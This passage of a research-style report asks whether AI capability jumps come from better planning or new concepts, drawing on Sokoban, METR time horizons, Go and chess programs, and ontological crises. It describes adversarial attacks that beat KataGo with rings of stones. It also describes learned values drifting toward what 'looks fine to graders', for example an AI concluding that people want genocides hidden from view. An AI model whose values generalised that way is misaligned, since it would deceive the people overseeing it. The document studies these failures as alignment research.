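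To check that the network uses this map, Bush and colleagues also tried to change the plan. They made 200 levels with a short and a long path for the keeper, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Without intervention, the agent chooses the short option. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity along the short option, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent solved the level the long way in 98.8 percent of keeper cases and 80.6 percent of box cases. With patterns from untrained probes, it did so in 27.8 and 4.1 percent.

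Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harsher test on a network of the same design, using standard hard levels. Their probe for box directions predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps in advance. When they changed the network's activity so that the probe indicated a different direction, the agent followed the new direction 49.3 percent of the time. Many of the failures involved moves that would obviously have ruined the level. When they counted an intervention as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked, the success rate was 82.5 percent.

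Taufeeque and colleagues' probe for the keeper's movements predicted fairly well, but interventions with it worked only 7.1 percent of the time, compared with the 98.8 percent that Bush and colleagues found. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the keeper's current square, on ordinary hard levels, while Bush and colleagues edited several squares, on levels built around two routes. Both results are compatible with a network that plans the boxes' routes first and then fits the keeper's path around them, as Bush and colleagues suspected from the mistakes in its plans.

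Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five "thinking steps" and applied the same probes after each of the 15 rounds of computation. The decoded plan matched the agent's later actions steadily better. Thinking steps also helped the agent solve more of 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels, with no change to its weights. Taufeeque and colleagues report that six thinking steps raise the success rate by 4.7 percent, with a slight drop beyond 16. Since Bush and colleagues used the same probes throughout, the improvement in the plan appears within a fixed vocabulary of squares and directions, as we would expect if the agent's planning improved without a change in its concepts.

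The agent seems to use thinking steps to plan further ahead. Bush and colleagues built 80 levels on the corridor pattern for each corridor length. The agent solved at least half of the levels at length 2 without any thinking steps, but it needed two steps to solve half at length 10 and three at length 14. In the examples they drew, the planned path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. Once the path reached the entrance, the agent stopped planning to block it.

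The agent even learned to give itself time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Forcing it to think for six steps removed about 75 percent of the early circles, so most of them probably delay a move until the plan is ready.

Extra time helps only up to a point. When Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger boards, it solved simple but long zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on anything larger, however much time it was given. In another of Bush and colleagues' tests, a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, but the agent sometimes kept to its old plan because it had not worked out that the new route was there, even though it could represent it.

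It is less clear whether the agent searches by comparing several plans. Bush and colleagues think the decoded plans look like the product of a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each candidate plan and didn't find one. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not generate rival plans and choose between them. If so, the agent gains depth but considers few alternatives, and describing it as searching through a set P is only loosely accurate.

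The agent learned the concepts it plans with during training. Bush and colleagues examined the network after every million moves for the first 50 million, and found that it began to benefit reliably from thinking steps only once the probes could decode the two concepts well. Extra thinking time could improve its plans only after it had learned these concepts. Comparing the agent's scores before and after training would show a single gain that combines learning the concepts with planning better with them.

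### What a longer time horizon can show

Scores for language-model agents have this problem too, because they usually compare one trained model with another. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents typically finish several times faster than people.

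In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November 2026 with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. It credits these figures to the news site The Information.

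METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. Long tasks are therefore chains of steps that depend on one another, where deeper planning and more reliable execution should help. Better concepts can help too, so a longer horizon may reflect better planning or execution, better concepts, or a combination. Suppose an agent completes a task with probability sⁿ, where s is its chance of getting each step right and n is the number of steps. It can improve either by raising s or by lowering n, and better concepts can lower n. A programmer who has the concept of a race condition, a bug that depends on which of two processes finishes first, might find in five steps a fault that takes another programmer fifty. In this simple model, needing a tenth of the steps helps about as much as making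 a tenth as many errors per step.

The results for individual tasks are more informative. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had failed at random half the time, it would have succeeded in all six attempts on only one task in 64. More careful execution would probably have helped on the tasks with mixed results, but it might not have helped much on the tasks GPT-5 always failed, because it may have lacked a concept, a fact or a line of reasoning.

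A sudden rise in the horizon may also come partly from the time scale used to measure it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the AI than tasks of 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty. The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every reanalysis, while a plausible systematic error in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

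METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models designed evaluations, none of which METR staff found useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models may plan well but lack the concepts that good judgement needs, or they may have those concepts but have had less practice in using them, because RL is harder to apply where nobody can check the result quickly.

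Researchers could adapt the Sokoban experiment by freezing an older model, giving it more time or more attempts, as pass@k tests do, and checking whether it catches up with a newer one. If it does, the older model already had the concepts it needed or could form them while working. If it doesn't, the newer model may have gained concepts or skill, because training can also build in skills that the older model would not show even with extra time.

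## Go and chess programs as hard cases for the distinction

In the Sokoban experiments, researchers froze a network and gave it more time. With Go and chess programs, researchers can also do the reverse, keeping the amount of search fixed and swapping in a network from a different point in training. The best-known design is DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its neural network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the game's result. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) then explores continuations, mostly those the network rates as promising, and uses the network to evaluate the new positions it reaches. The number of "visits" measures how much the program searches.

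The program's goal is always to win, so its forecast is not a learned value in this report's sense. The forecast is part of the world model, as are the rules, which determine exactly what board each move leads to. More search visits with the same network should therefore be a planning gain, and a network that distinguishes between positions in new ways should be a conceptual gain.

### A ring of stones

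Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are called its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. To judge whether a group is safe, players need to know how many liberties it has and whether it can gain more.

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program, and with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program purely to beat KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to its weights.

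The adversary first places a small clump of stones where they normally could not survive. KataGo surrounds the clump with a closed ring of its own stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary loosely surrounds the ring. KataGo could easily break out or connect the ring to its other stones, but it plays elsewhere. The adversary then fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures the whole group, which usually decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

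The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the adversary's game records and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

### Why more search helps only partly

MCTS depends on the network's evaluations of the positions it reaches. If the network misjudges the ring in all of them, a wider search repeats the mistake. Search fixes the mistake only when it reaches the capture, because the ring is then off the board and the network can evaluate what is left.

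KataGo's developer, David Wu, tried to fix the network itself by starting about 0.08 percent of its training games from positions with rings, beginning in December 2022. The original adversary almost stopped winning, but its win rate recovered after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked a version with much more of this training. They also built two defences of their own: nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other, and a vision transformer, which is a different type of network. New adversaries beat all three systems, mostly with new kinds of ring.

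| Network under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| Network after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
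| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Different networks faced different adversaries, so the win rates can be compared only within a network. The adversary wins less often as KataGo searches more, but it still usually wins at ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The fall might have occurred only because KataGo forms fewer rings when it searches more. To check, Wang and colleagues took ten lost games and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. KataGo had chosen a wrong move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but it found a winning move in eight with 500,000. So more search does improve its judgement of rings. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

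The adversary also adapted: an early version captured the ring about 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save it, while a later version, which had trained against deeper search, took about 8.4 moves. This makes sense if search helps KataGo only when it reaches the capture, because the adversary can then win by delaying the capture.

Other weaknesses disappear with very little search. Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, by tricking it into passing too early, but could not exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more. The comparison is a little unfair because this adversary had never trained against an opponent that searched. Similarly, one of Tseng and colleagues' ring attacks on the network from the nine-round defence won 81 percent of games when that network used 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096.

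### What KataGo lacks

The Go program KataGo responds to rings of stones, but it seems to lack a concept of a safe group that works for groups of any shape. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by only a stone or two, so that one contained a complete ring and the other a broken one. The score, the safety of every group and the best moves were practically the same, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. Two or three channels in one layer of the network also differed across the whole board. Tseng and colleagues conclude that Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes, which amateurs learn easily. This is probably close to the truth, but it may not identify exactly what the programs lack.

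Wu has suggested that the network learned a local method for judging whether a group is alive, and that this method fails on larger groups. Such a method might, for example, pass a running count of liberties from stone to stone, which would count some liberties twice when the stones form a loop. KataGo's version of "safe group" would then match a human player's in almost every ordinary game but differ for groups that form a ring.

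KataGo might naturally learn a local method, because its convolutional network represents the board by building up from small neighbourhoods. A transformer can relate distant points directly, but the one that Tseng and colleagues trained had the same weakness. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two designs in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the mixed network cut the attack's success rate from 70 to 24 percent. This is encouraging, but the adversary had trained against KataGo, not the new network. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against a fixed attack but much harder to stop a newly trained one.

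### How AlphaZero acquires concepts

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in a network that had only played against itself. They took many concepts from the chess engine Stockfish, such as king safety and mobility, and defined 116 more, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained linear probes to predict each concept from the activity in each layer of the network, at many points during a million training steps.

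Many concepts became more readable from around 32,000 steps. The network's play changed in the same period. It adopted the opening move 1.e4, which advances the king's pawn two squares, within about 10,000 steps, or one percent of the training run. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, compared games between successive versions before seeing the other results. He thought that the 32,000-step version had a solid grasp of piece values, which the 16,000-step version lacked, and that the 64,000-step version differed mainly in understanding king safety better.

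Many distinctions appear quickly in AlphaZero's network, and its play changes with them, which looks like a conceptual jump. But a probe shows only that a concept correlates with the network's activity, and the network may be using something else that usually accompanies the concept. The timing also depends on the training settings. In the same period, AlphaZero's search improved too, partly because of how AlphaZero trains.

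During a training game, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move. The share of visits that each move receives is usually a better guide than the network's first guess, because the search has looked at what comes next. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a term that keeps the weights small. Here

- z is the result of the game and v is the network's forecast of it,
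- p(a) is the probability the network gives to move a,
- π(a) is the probability the search gives to move a.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 5 percent, but search shows that the move wins a piece four moves later and raises the probability to 60 percent. Training then raises the network's own probability for the move. After many similar cases, the network gives such moves a high probability without any search. It can't do this by memorising positions, because most positions it meets are new. It has to compute some property of the board that indicates when search would favour such a move. If none of its earlier features indicated this, a planning gain has become a conceptual gain. If its existing features were enough, training has only changed how much weight it gives them.

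McGrath and colleagues found a sign of this process. They could read from the network whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network must have learned to do at least one move of the lookahead itself.

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied when a program learns to represent and use concepts in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. One basic concept is the bridge, a pair of stones that can be connected through either of two empty cells, so if the opponent takes one cell, the player can take the other. They trained probes to detect nine such concepts in the program's network and built boards on which the program could win only by using the concept correctly. They ran both tests on 21 versions of an AlphaZero-style program from across its training. The program generally began to use the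 concepts, with the help of search, before probes got better at detecting them in the network. This fits the idea that search finds a concept and the network then learns it through training, although Lovering and colleagues did not show that one caused the other.

Better evaluation also improves search. AlphaZero starts out giving all 20 possible first moves in chess about equal probability. By the end of training, its uncertainty is about equivalent to choosing among seven or eight equally likely moves. If every turn had 20 options, 800 simulations could cover all sequences of two moves but not of three, whereas with seven options they could cover all sequences of three. MCTS doesn't spread its visits evenly, but McGrath and colleagues make the same general point that ruling out bad moves leaves more visits for looking deeper.

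The process may also explain why KataGo misjudges rings. The network can learn from search only about positions that come up in training, and large rings are very rare when KataGo plays itself. Even common positions may teach it little if the result doesn't depend on how it plays them. In Hex, some cells are "dead", meaning they cannot affect the result whoever fills them. The trained program still wasted moves on such cells in about a quarter of the tests, perhaps because a wasted move rarely loses a game it is already winning.

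### Concepts that human games do not contain

Probes can only find concepts that somebody has already thought of. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for new ones by comparing the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines its search had rejected. For each case, the researchers looked for a direction in the network's activity that scored higher along the preferred line than along the rejected ones.

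The researchers then tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They also compared the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games and from human games, and kept only the candidates better described by the activity from AlphaZero's games.

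Four leading grandmasters, including Kramnik, attempted puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 percent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44. Each player attempted only 36 to 48 puzzles, and no comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, so some of the improvement may reflect easier puzzles or general familiarity with AlphaZero's style. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

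It is less clear that the grandmasters learned new concepts in the partition sense. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it. The pawn move weakens the opponent's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice worthwhile. A grandmaster already has terms for all of this. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position. For example, it gives less weight to the value of the pieces and more to space and activity. The novelty filter doesn't settle the question either. It compares how AlphaZero's network represents the positions people reach and the positions AlphaZero reaches, and a grandmaster might have a concept but seldom get the chance to use it.

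### Move 37

The most famous possible example of a machine forming a new concept comes from 2016, when AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. On move 37 of their second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players knew this kind of move well, but they thought that playing it on the fifth line gave the opponent too much territory along the edge. AlphaGo's developers said the program had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in ten thousand.

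On one reading, the move came from search. It was a familiar type of move in an unusual location, and AlphaGo chose it because the search results outweighed the low initial probability from its policy network. On the other reading, the benefits lay too far ahead for search to reach, so AlphaGo could have chosen the move only if its evaluation network rated the resulting positions highly. That network would then have had to estimate the value of stones near the centre more accurately than people did. Even so, it might have done this by weighing familiar concepts differently.

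The commentators' surprise at move 37 is consistent with the program having new concepts or only better search. A better test would be to run the same search with an evaluation network trained only on human games. If the program still chose move 37, the choice would be mostly due to search.

### Is the difference one of degree?

In a game with fixed rules and a finite number of positions, unlimited search would find the best move without any concepts. One could regard a concept as a shortcut that saves search, and AlphaZero's training as a way of producing shortcuts. On this view, conceptual and planning gains differ only in whether the program does the computation in training or in search during play. The ten ring positions offer some support, because in eight of them half a million visits made up for what the network could not evaluate correctly without search.

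However, search is sometimes a very inefficient substitute for a concept. A search of a billion visits failed on positions of a kind that a novice can learn to handle from a brief explanation. A concept also carries over to new cases. Someone who understands why rings are vulnerable can recognise the next one, whatever its size, but a search that saves one ring doesn't make a frozen network any better at judging another.

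The shortcut view also depends on having the exact rules. Outside games, an agent usually has to search with a learned world model. The maintenance robot whose model has only the states "running" and "stopped" could compare a million repair plans without finding one that depends on noticing a worn bearing.

The difference between a change in concepts and a gain in planning or skill alone is one of degree when judging how well a program plays a given position in a game with known rules. It is closer to a difference in kind when the program faces new cases or has a world model that leaves something out. AlphaZero's search and evaluation keep improving each other during training, so it may be impossible to say how much of the gain over a whole run comes from each kind of change. The distinction works best for a frozen network or a single update.

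### Three tests

If a new version of a program can do something the old version cannot, such as saving its rings, a researcher could ask three questions.

**Does more search close the gap?** The researcher gives the old network more search until it matches the new version or reaches a limit, much as a frozen language model is given more attempts. The limit has to be set in advance, because in Go enough search would close any gap. If there is an opponent, it should be allowed to train against the larger search, or the test will make search look too effective. Developers can also run today's network with extra search to get some idea of what a planning jump would do, but a concept that the network has not yet formed is much harder to preview.

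**Can the old network's features express the new skill?** The researcher trains the same simple probe on both networks, such as one that predicts whether a ring is about to be lost. If it works equally well on both, the new network probably just uses distinctions already present in the old one differently. The probe has to be simple because the board contains all the information, so a powerful probe could compute the answer itself. Lovering and colleagues controlled for this by training probes on boards with the cells shuffled. The researcher should also probe every layer, because McGrath and colleagues found that some concepts are readable in early layers and fade in later ones. As in Sokoban, the researcher still has to check that the network uses what the probe finds. When Schut and colleagues strengthened known chess concepts in AlphaZero's activity, it solved more of the matching puzzles.

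**Can the new concept be taught separately?** The researcher trains the old network on a small set of examples, keeps its search fixed and tests it on new cases. A second copy trains on random positions for comparison. In experiments by Schut and colleagues, a student network learned in 50 passes through a small set of examples what would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 in self-play. Success shows that the skill can be taught on its own from a few examples, but the network may have learned only to weigh its old features differently, so the probe test is still necessary.

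The ring attack answers the first question fairly clearly, since even enormous amounts of search often fail against it. The evidence on the second question is incomplete. The old KataGo network responds to rings, but this doesn't show that its features can express whether a ring is safe. On the third question, people learn the concept easily, but training KataGo on rings has mostly taught it to handle the kinds it has already seen.

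## How a changed world model can break a learned value

Suppose an AI system learned medicine from ancient Greek physicians and became disposed to keep each patient's four humours (blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile) in balance. It then studies modern physiology and forms a new world model that predicts illness far better, but contains neither black bile nor any bodily state that corresponds to a balance of the four humours. The system still picks the plan with the highest V(M(p)), but M no longer describes outcomes in the terms V uses to rank them. This is an ontological crisis, and it can end in several ways.

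The value may become undefined because no combination of the new concepts matches the old one, as happened to "fish" when the warden classified animals purely by descent. The value then has no effect, and the agent's other dispositions determine what it does. An agent that loses a goal stops pursuing it, which may be harmless, but an agent that loses a restraint, such as a refusal to bleed weak patients, will pursue its remaining goals without that restraint.

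The value may become ambiguous because the old concept has split into several that used to go together. Doctors faced this in the mid-twentieth century, when ventilators began to keep hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working. Until then, "keep the patient alive" had covered both heart and brain, and nobody had needed to choose between them. The ambiguity does no harm as long as the new concepts still apply to the same cases.

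Or the value may attach to the wrong successor concept. The medical system might go on balancing the nearest things it can measure, such as the level of bile acids in the blood. It would then pursue a clear goal competently while judging many sick people to be healthy. This is probably the most dangerous outcome, because the agent shows no sign of confusion.

### Translating a goal into a new ontology

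In 2011 de Blanc proposed a procedure for adapting an agent's goal to a new ontology. The programmers write a utility function U for an ontology they understand, and the agent later replaces that ontology with a better one.

Each ontology is a model with a finite number of hidden states. At every step the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state at random, with probabilities given by the model, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on the state. O₀ is the old ontology and O₁ is the new one. For each action x, the matrices T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ hold the probabilities of moving between states, and A₀ and A₁ hold the probabilities of the sensor readings. The agent's actions and sensors are the same in both ontologies.

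The map φ runs from new states to old ones. For each new state s, it gives the probability φ(t | s) that s corresponds to the old state t. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) U(t).

Mathematicians write this composed function as U ∘ φ. If an old state splits into several new ones that all map back to it, they all receive the same utility, so the method resolves the ambiguity by ignoring the new distinction. For example, if a beating heart with a working brain and one without both map to "alive", the agent will value them equally.

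To find φ, de Blanc requires that it depend only on the structure of the two models and not on how anybody has labelled the states. If the models have identical structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if they are nearly identical, it should nearly do so. A second map, ψ, runs from old states to new. (De Blanc writes it as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.) Each model should then be able to stand in for the other. To predict what an action does in the new ontology, the agent can translate its state into the old one, apply the action there and translate the result back. The answer should be close to the new ontology's own prediction. The same should hold in reverse, and a state and its translation should produce similar sensor readings. So φ and ψ are the maps that minimise

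Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. It is zero when the two matrices agree and large when the approximation gives a low probability to something likely under the original model.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for the fourth square and 0 for the others. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

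A simple program started from random maps and kept making small changes that lowered the total. The best of ten runs gave this result:

| New square | Old square it corresponds to | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The middle square has no counterpart in the old corridor, so the map divides it almost equally between two old squares. Both had utility 0, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end. If its goal had been the third of the four old squares, the new utilities would have been 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. The agent would still have a sensible destination, but it would value the middle square about half as much as the destination.

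De Blanc remarks that translating from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. That is true at the ends of the corridor but not in the middle. An agent that starts in the new middle square and translates to the old ontology and back has only a 0.276 probability of ending up in the same square. The goal survives because the translation loses information about squares that the goal doesn't distinguish.

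The example is also easy because the corridors have almost the same structure and the goal square is the only one in each corridor where the agent sees "right end". Because that reading is unique, the terms with A₀ and A₁ tie the new fifth square firmly to the old fourth.

### A lamp in a sealed box

As an example without such a reading, suppose an agent wants a lamp in a sealed box to be on. It can wait or press a button that toggles the lamp. Its sensors show the same thing whether the lamp is on or off. In its old ontology, "on" has utility 1 and "off" has utility 0. Then it learns about electricity and describes the box as having "current" or "no current".

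In both ontologies, waiting changes nothing and pressing the button swaps the two states. One map matches "current" with "on", as the programmers would want, and the reverse map matches it with "off". Both make every term of the criterion zero, which is the best possible score. A program that starts from random maps should find each about equally often, and with the reverse map the agent will work to keep the lamp off. The criterion gives the right map no advantage because "on" and "off" differ in the old model only in their labels and utilities, and the method uses neither to find φ.

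A realistic agent would have more evidence. The lamp might warm the box or raise the electricity bill, and any such effect on the sensors would distinguish the possible translations. A rich world model is therefore easier to translate in this respect. But some things designers care about leave few traces. A patient who is well and one who hides her pain may behave almost identically for a long time, and a small error in either model could then determine which state the agent values.

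The method also always gives the agent a map, because some map always minimises the divergence, even if the best one is terrible, as it would be for the humours. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, notes that it is too slow for large ontologies, and presents it as a starting point for work on the problem. An obvious improvement would be for the agent to treat a high remaining divergence as a warning.

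### Model splintering

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong built a theory around such warnings. He uses the term "model splintering" for cases in which a change of model makes it unclear how to apply old concepts, or goals defined with them. *“Generalised” models* gives the example of a Croatian in the 1980s who was both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. While Yugoslavia lasted, this person could usually satisfy both strong loyalties together. After it broke up, the same person had to decide which mattered most, and their earlier convictions didn't settle the question.

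In the formal version, a model consists of a set of features, the environments in which it applies, and probabilities that link the features. A refinement is a better model with a map q that takes new environments back to old ones. For a reward R defined on the old features, a new reward R* is an acceptable extension if

R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every new environment e that has an old counterpart. Many different extensions usually pass this test. The refinement splinters the reward if several simple extensions pass but disagree about environments that the agent may meet.

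Armstrong illustrates this with a sorting robot, borrowed from an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The robot separates "rubes", smooth red cubes that contain palladium and don't glow, from "bleggs", furry blue eggs that contain vanadium and glow. Its reward is the number of red objects it sorts as rubes. In training, the reward would be the same if it counted cubes, smooth objects or objects that don't glow instead. One of Armstrong's slides then shows a furry red egg that contains vanadium and doesn't glow, so it matches the rubes in colour and lack of glow but the bleggs in shape, texture and content.

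De Blanc's method would settle on one translation, whereas Armstrong wants the agent to notice that several are possible. The agent could then ask a person, or choose actions that are acceptable under all the extensions. This seems a better response to an ambiguous value, but it depends heavily on what counts as a "simple" extension. One could always define an extension that counts every red object except one particular cube. Unless some rule excludes such extensions, every refinement of the world model would splinter every reward, and the agent would get a warning every time. If the rule is too strict, the agent may consider only one extension, which could be the wrong one.

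A value can also splinter without any conceptual change. The robot may have been able to perceive colour, shape and texture all along, so the strange egg would present a new combination of features but no new concept. Similarly, a classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs will probably misjudge a white cat, although the classifier itself hasn't changed. An unfamiliar environment can therefore splinter a value, as a conceptual jump can, and a strong planner might create such an environment by itself.

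### The pointers problem

De Blanc and Armstrong start from a goal that made sense in the old ontology. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, argues in *The Pointers Problem* that a similar difficulty arises when one agent tries to learn another's values, even if neither agent's ontology changes.

People mostly care about things they infer, such as trees or other people's happiness, and rarely about the raw signals that reach their eyes and ears. Statisticians call these inferred quantities latent variables. Wentworth models a person as choosing actions that maximise the expected value of u(X), where X is the latent variables in that person's own world model. The person wants X itself to be a certain way, and wouldn't be satisfied with a mistaken belief that it was. For example, they want even strangers they will never meet to be happy.

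An AI that wants to help this person would inherit their mistakes if it adopted their world model, but if it used a better model, their utility function u may have nothing to apply to. Wentworth's extreme case is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. That person's other values mostly don't depend on ghosts, so they wouldn't change. The loss is more serious for somebody who treats honesty and family duty as obligations to ancestral spirits, because a large part of their ethics loses its stated basis at once.

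Wentworth also describes how such a mismatch could arise in training. An AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They rank a world low if its pictures show mass graves, but they don't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out, so the AI concludes that people want genocides kept out of the news.

A conceptual jump could make this worse. A weak model might have a single category for situations that are fine and look fine to the people who grade them. When a better model separates the two, the learned value becomes ambiguous. If training continues, it will tend to favour "looks fine to graders" over "is fine", because the rewards came from the graders' impressions, including the mistaken ones.

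### Can the value follow the concept?

An agent that learns new concepts can also keep its old ones. Engineers still use Newtonian mechanics although physicists have replaced it, and the language model that learned a scrambled order for the days of the week also kept the usual one. If the old concept stays available, a value that depends on it still has its input. This is probably why people who learn that their relatives are made of atoms still care about them.

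However, a network keeps a concept only if something in training favours keeping it. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, most of the influential features were shared between a checkpoint at about 4 billion tokens of pretraining and one at about 286 billion, but many mattered at only one of the two. Some features that had shaped the model's behaviour therefore lost their influence without any loss of accuracy. The designers may not even want the network to keep the old concept. For example, a doctor who still used heartbeat as the sign of life would keep ventilating patients who were brain-dead.

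Another proposal, anchoring the value to the original ontology, still requires translation. The agent may form any beliefs about the world, but it must judge outcomes in its original terms. Because it now predicts outcomes in its new terms, it needs something like φ to work out whether they count as successes in the old ones.

A value that refers only to sensor readings avoids ontological crises, because the readings don't depend on the ontology and so the value never needs translating. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, has a value of this kind, since it maximises the reward signal it receives. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers want changes in the world, and the signal is only a proxy for those changes, which the agent might manipulate.

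A more hopeful objection is that a value defined through the world model may improve along with it. A weak model's concept of suffering might cover only cries and grimaces. A better model's concept also covers the suffering of patients who can't move, and a disposition to relieve suffering then extends to them without further training. This works particularly well if the agent treats its present concept as provisional. Someone who wants to get rid of their depression can trust a psychiatrist whose concept of depression is quite different from their own, because they want the condition gone, whatever it turns out to be.

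A better world model improves every concept a value might be attached to, including the wrong ones. It makes the agent better at recognising suffering and also better at predicting what graders will approve of. Which improvement matters depends on which concept the value was attached to before the jump. Tests at the earlier level of capability may not reveal this, because both concepts would have led to the same answers there.

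### Shared abstractions

The objection with the widest scope is Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. The molecules in a container of gas have an enormous number of positions and velocities, but almost everything that matters to somebody across the room fits into a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth conjectures that most of the world is like this, and that very different learning systems will arrive at roughly the same summaries because they are the useful ones. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of an alien with a radically different world model, who could still notice that examining one tree gives information about others.

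If the hypothesis holds for the concepts that matter ethically, conceptual jumps are much less dangerous. A more capable agent would add detail to concepts such as "person" or "pain" without redrawing them, and it would be obvious how to carry the old value over. De Blanc's example of a crisis supports this. An agent taught classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, then learns quantum mechanics, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects. Physicists went through the same change and still have a concept of temperature.

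The argument has weak points, though. Trees and temperature are good candidates for natural abstractions, but honour and informed consent are less obvious ones. A proxy such as "what the people in charge approve of" can also be a natural abstraction, because it is very useful to predict. And even if a human and an AI share a concept, training still has to attach the value to it.

Go programs offer a little evidence against the hypothesis. The convolutional networks and the vision transformer that misjudged rings of stones resembled each other but not people. However, Go has artificial rules, so it may be an unfair test of a claim about the physical world.

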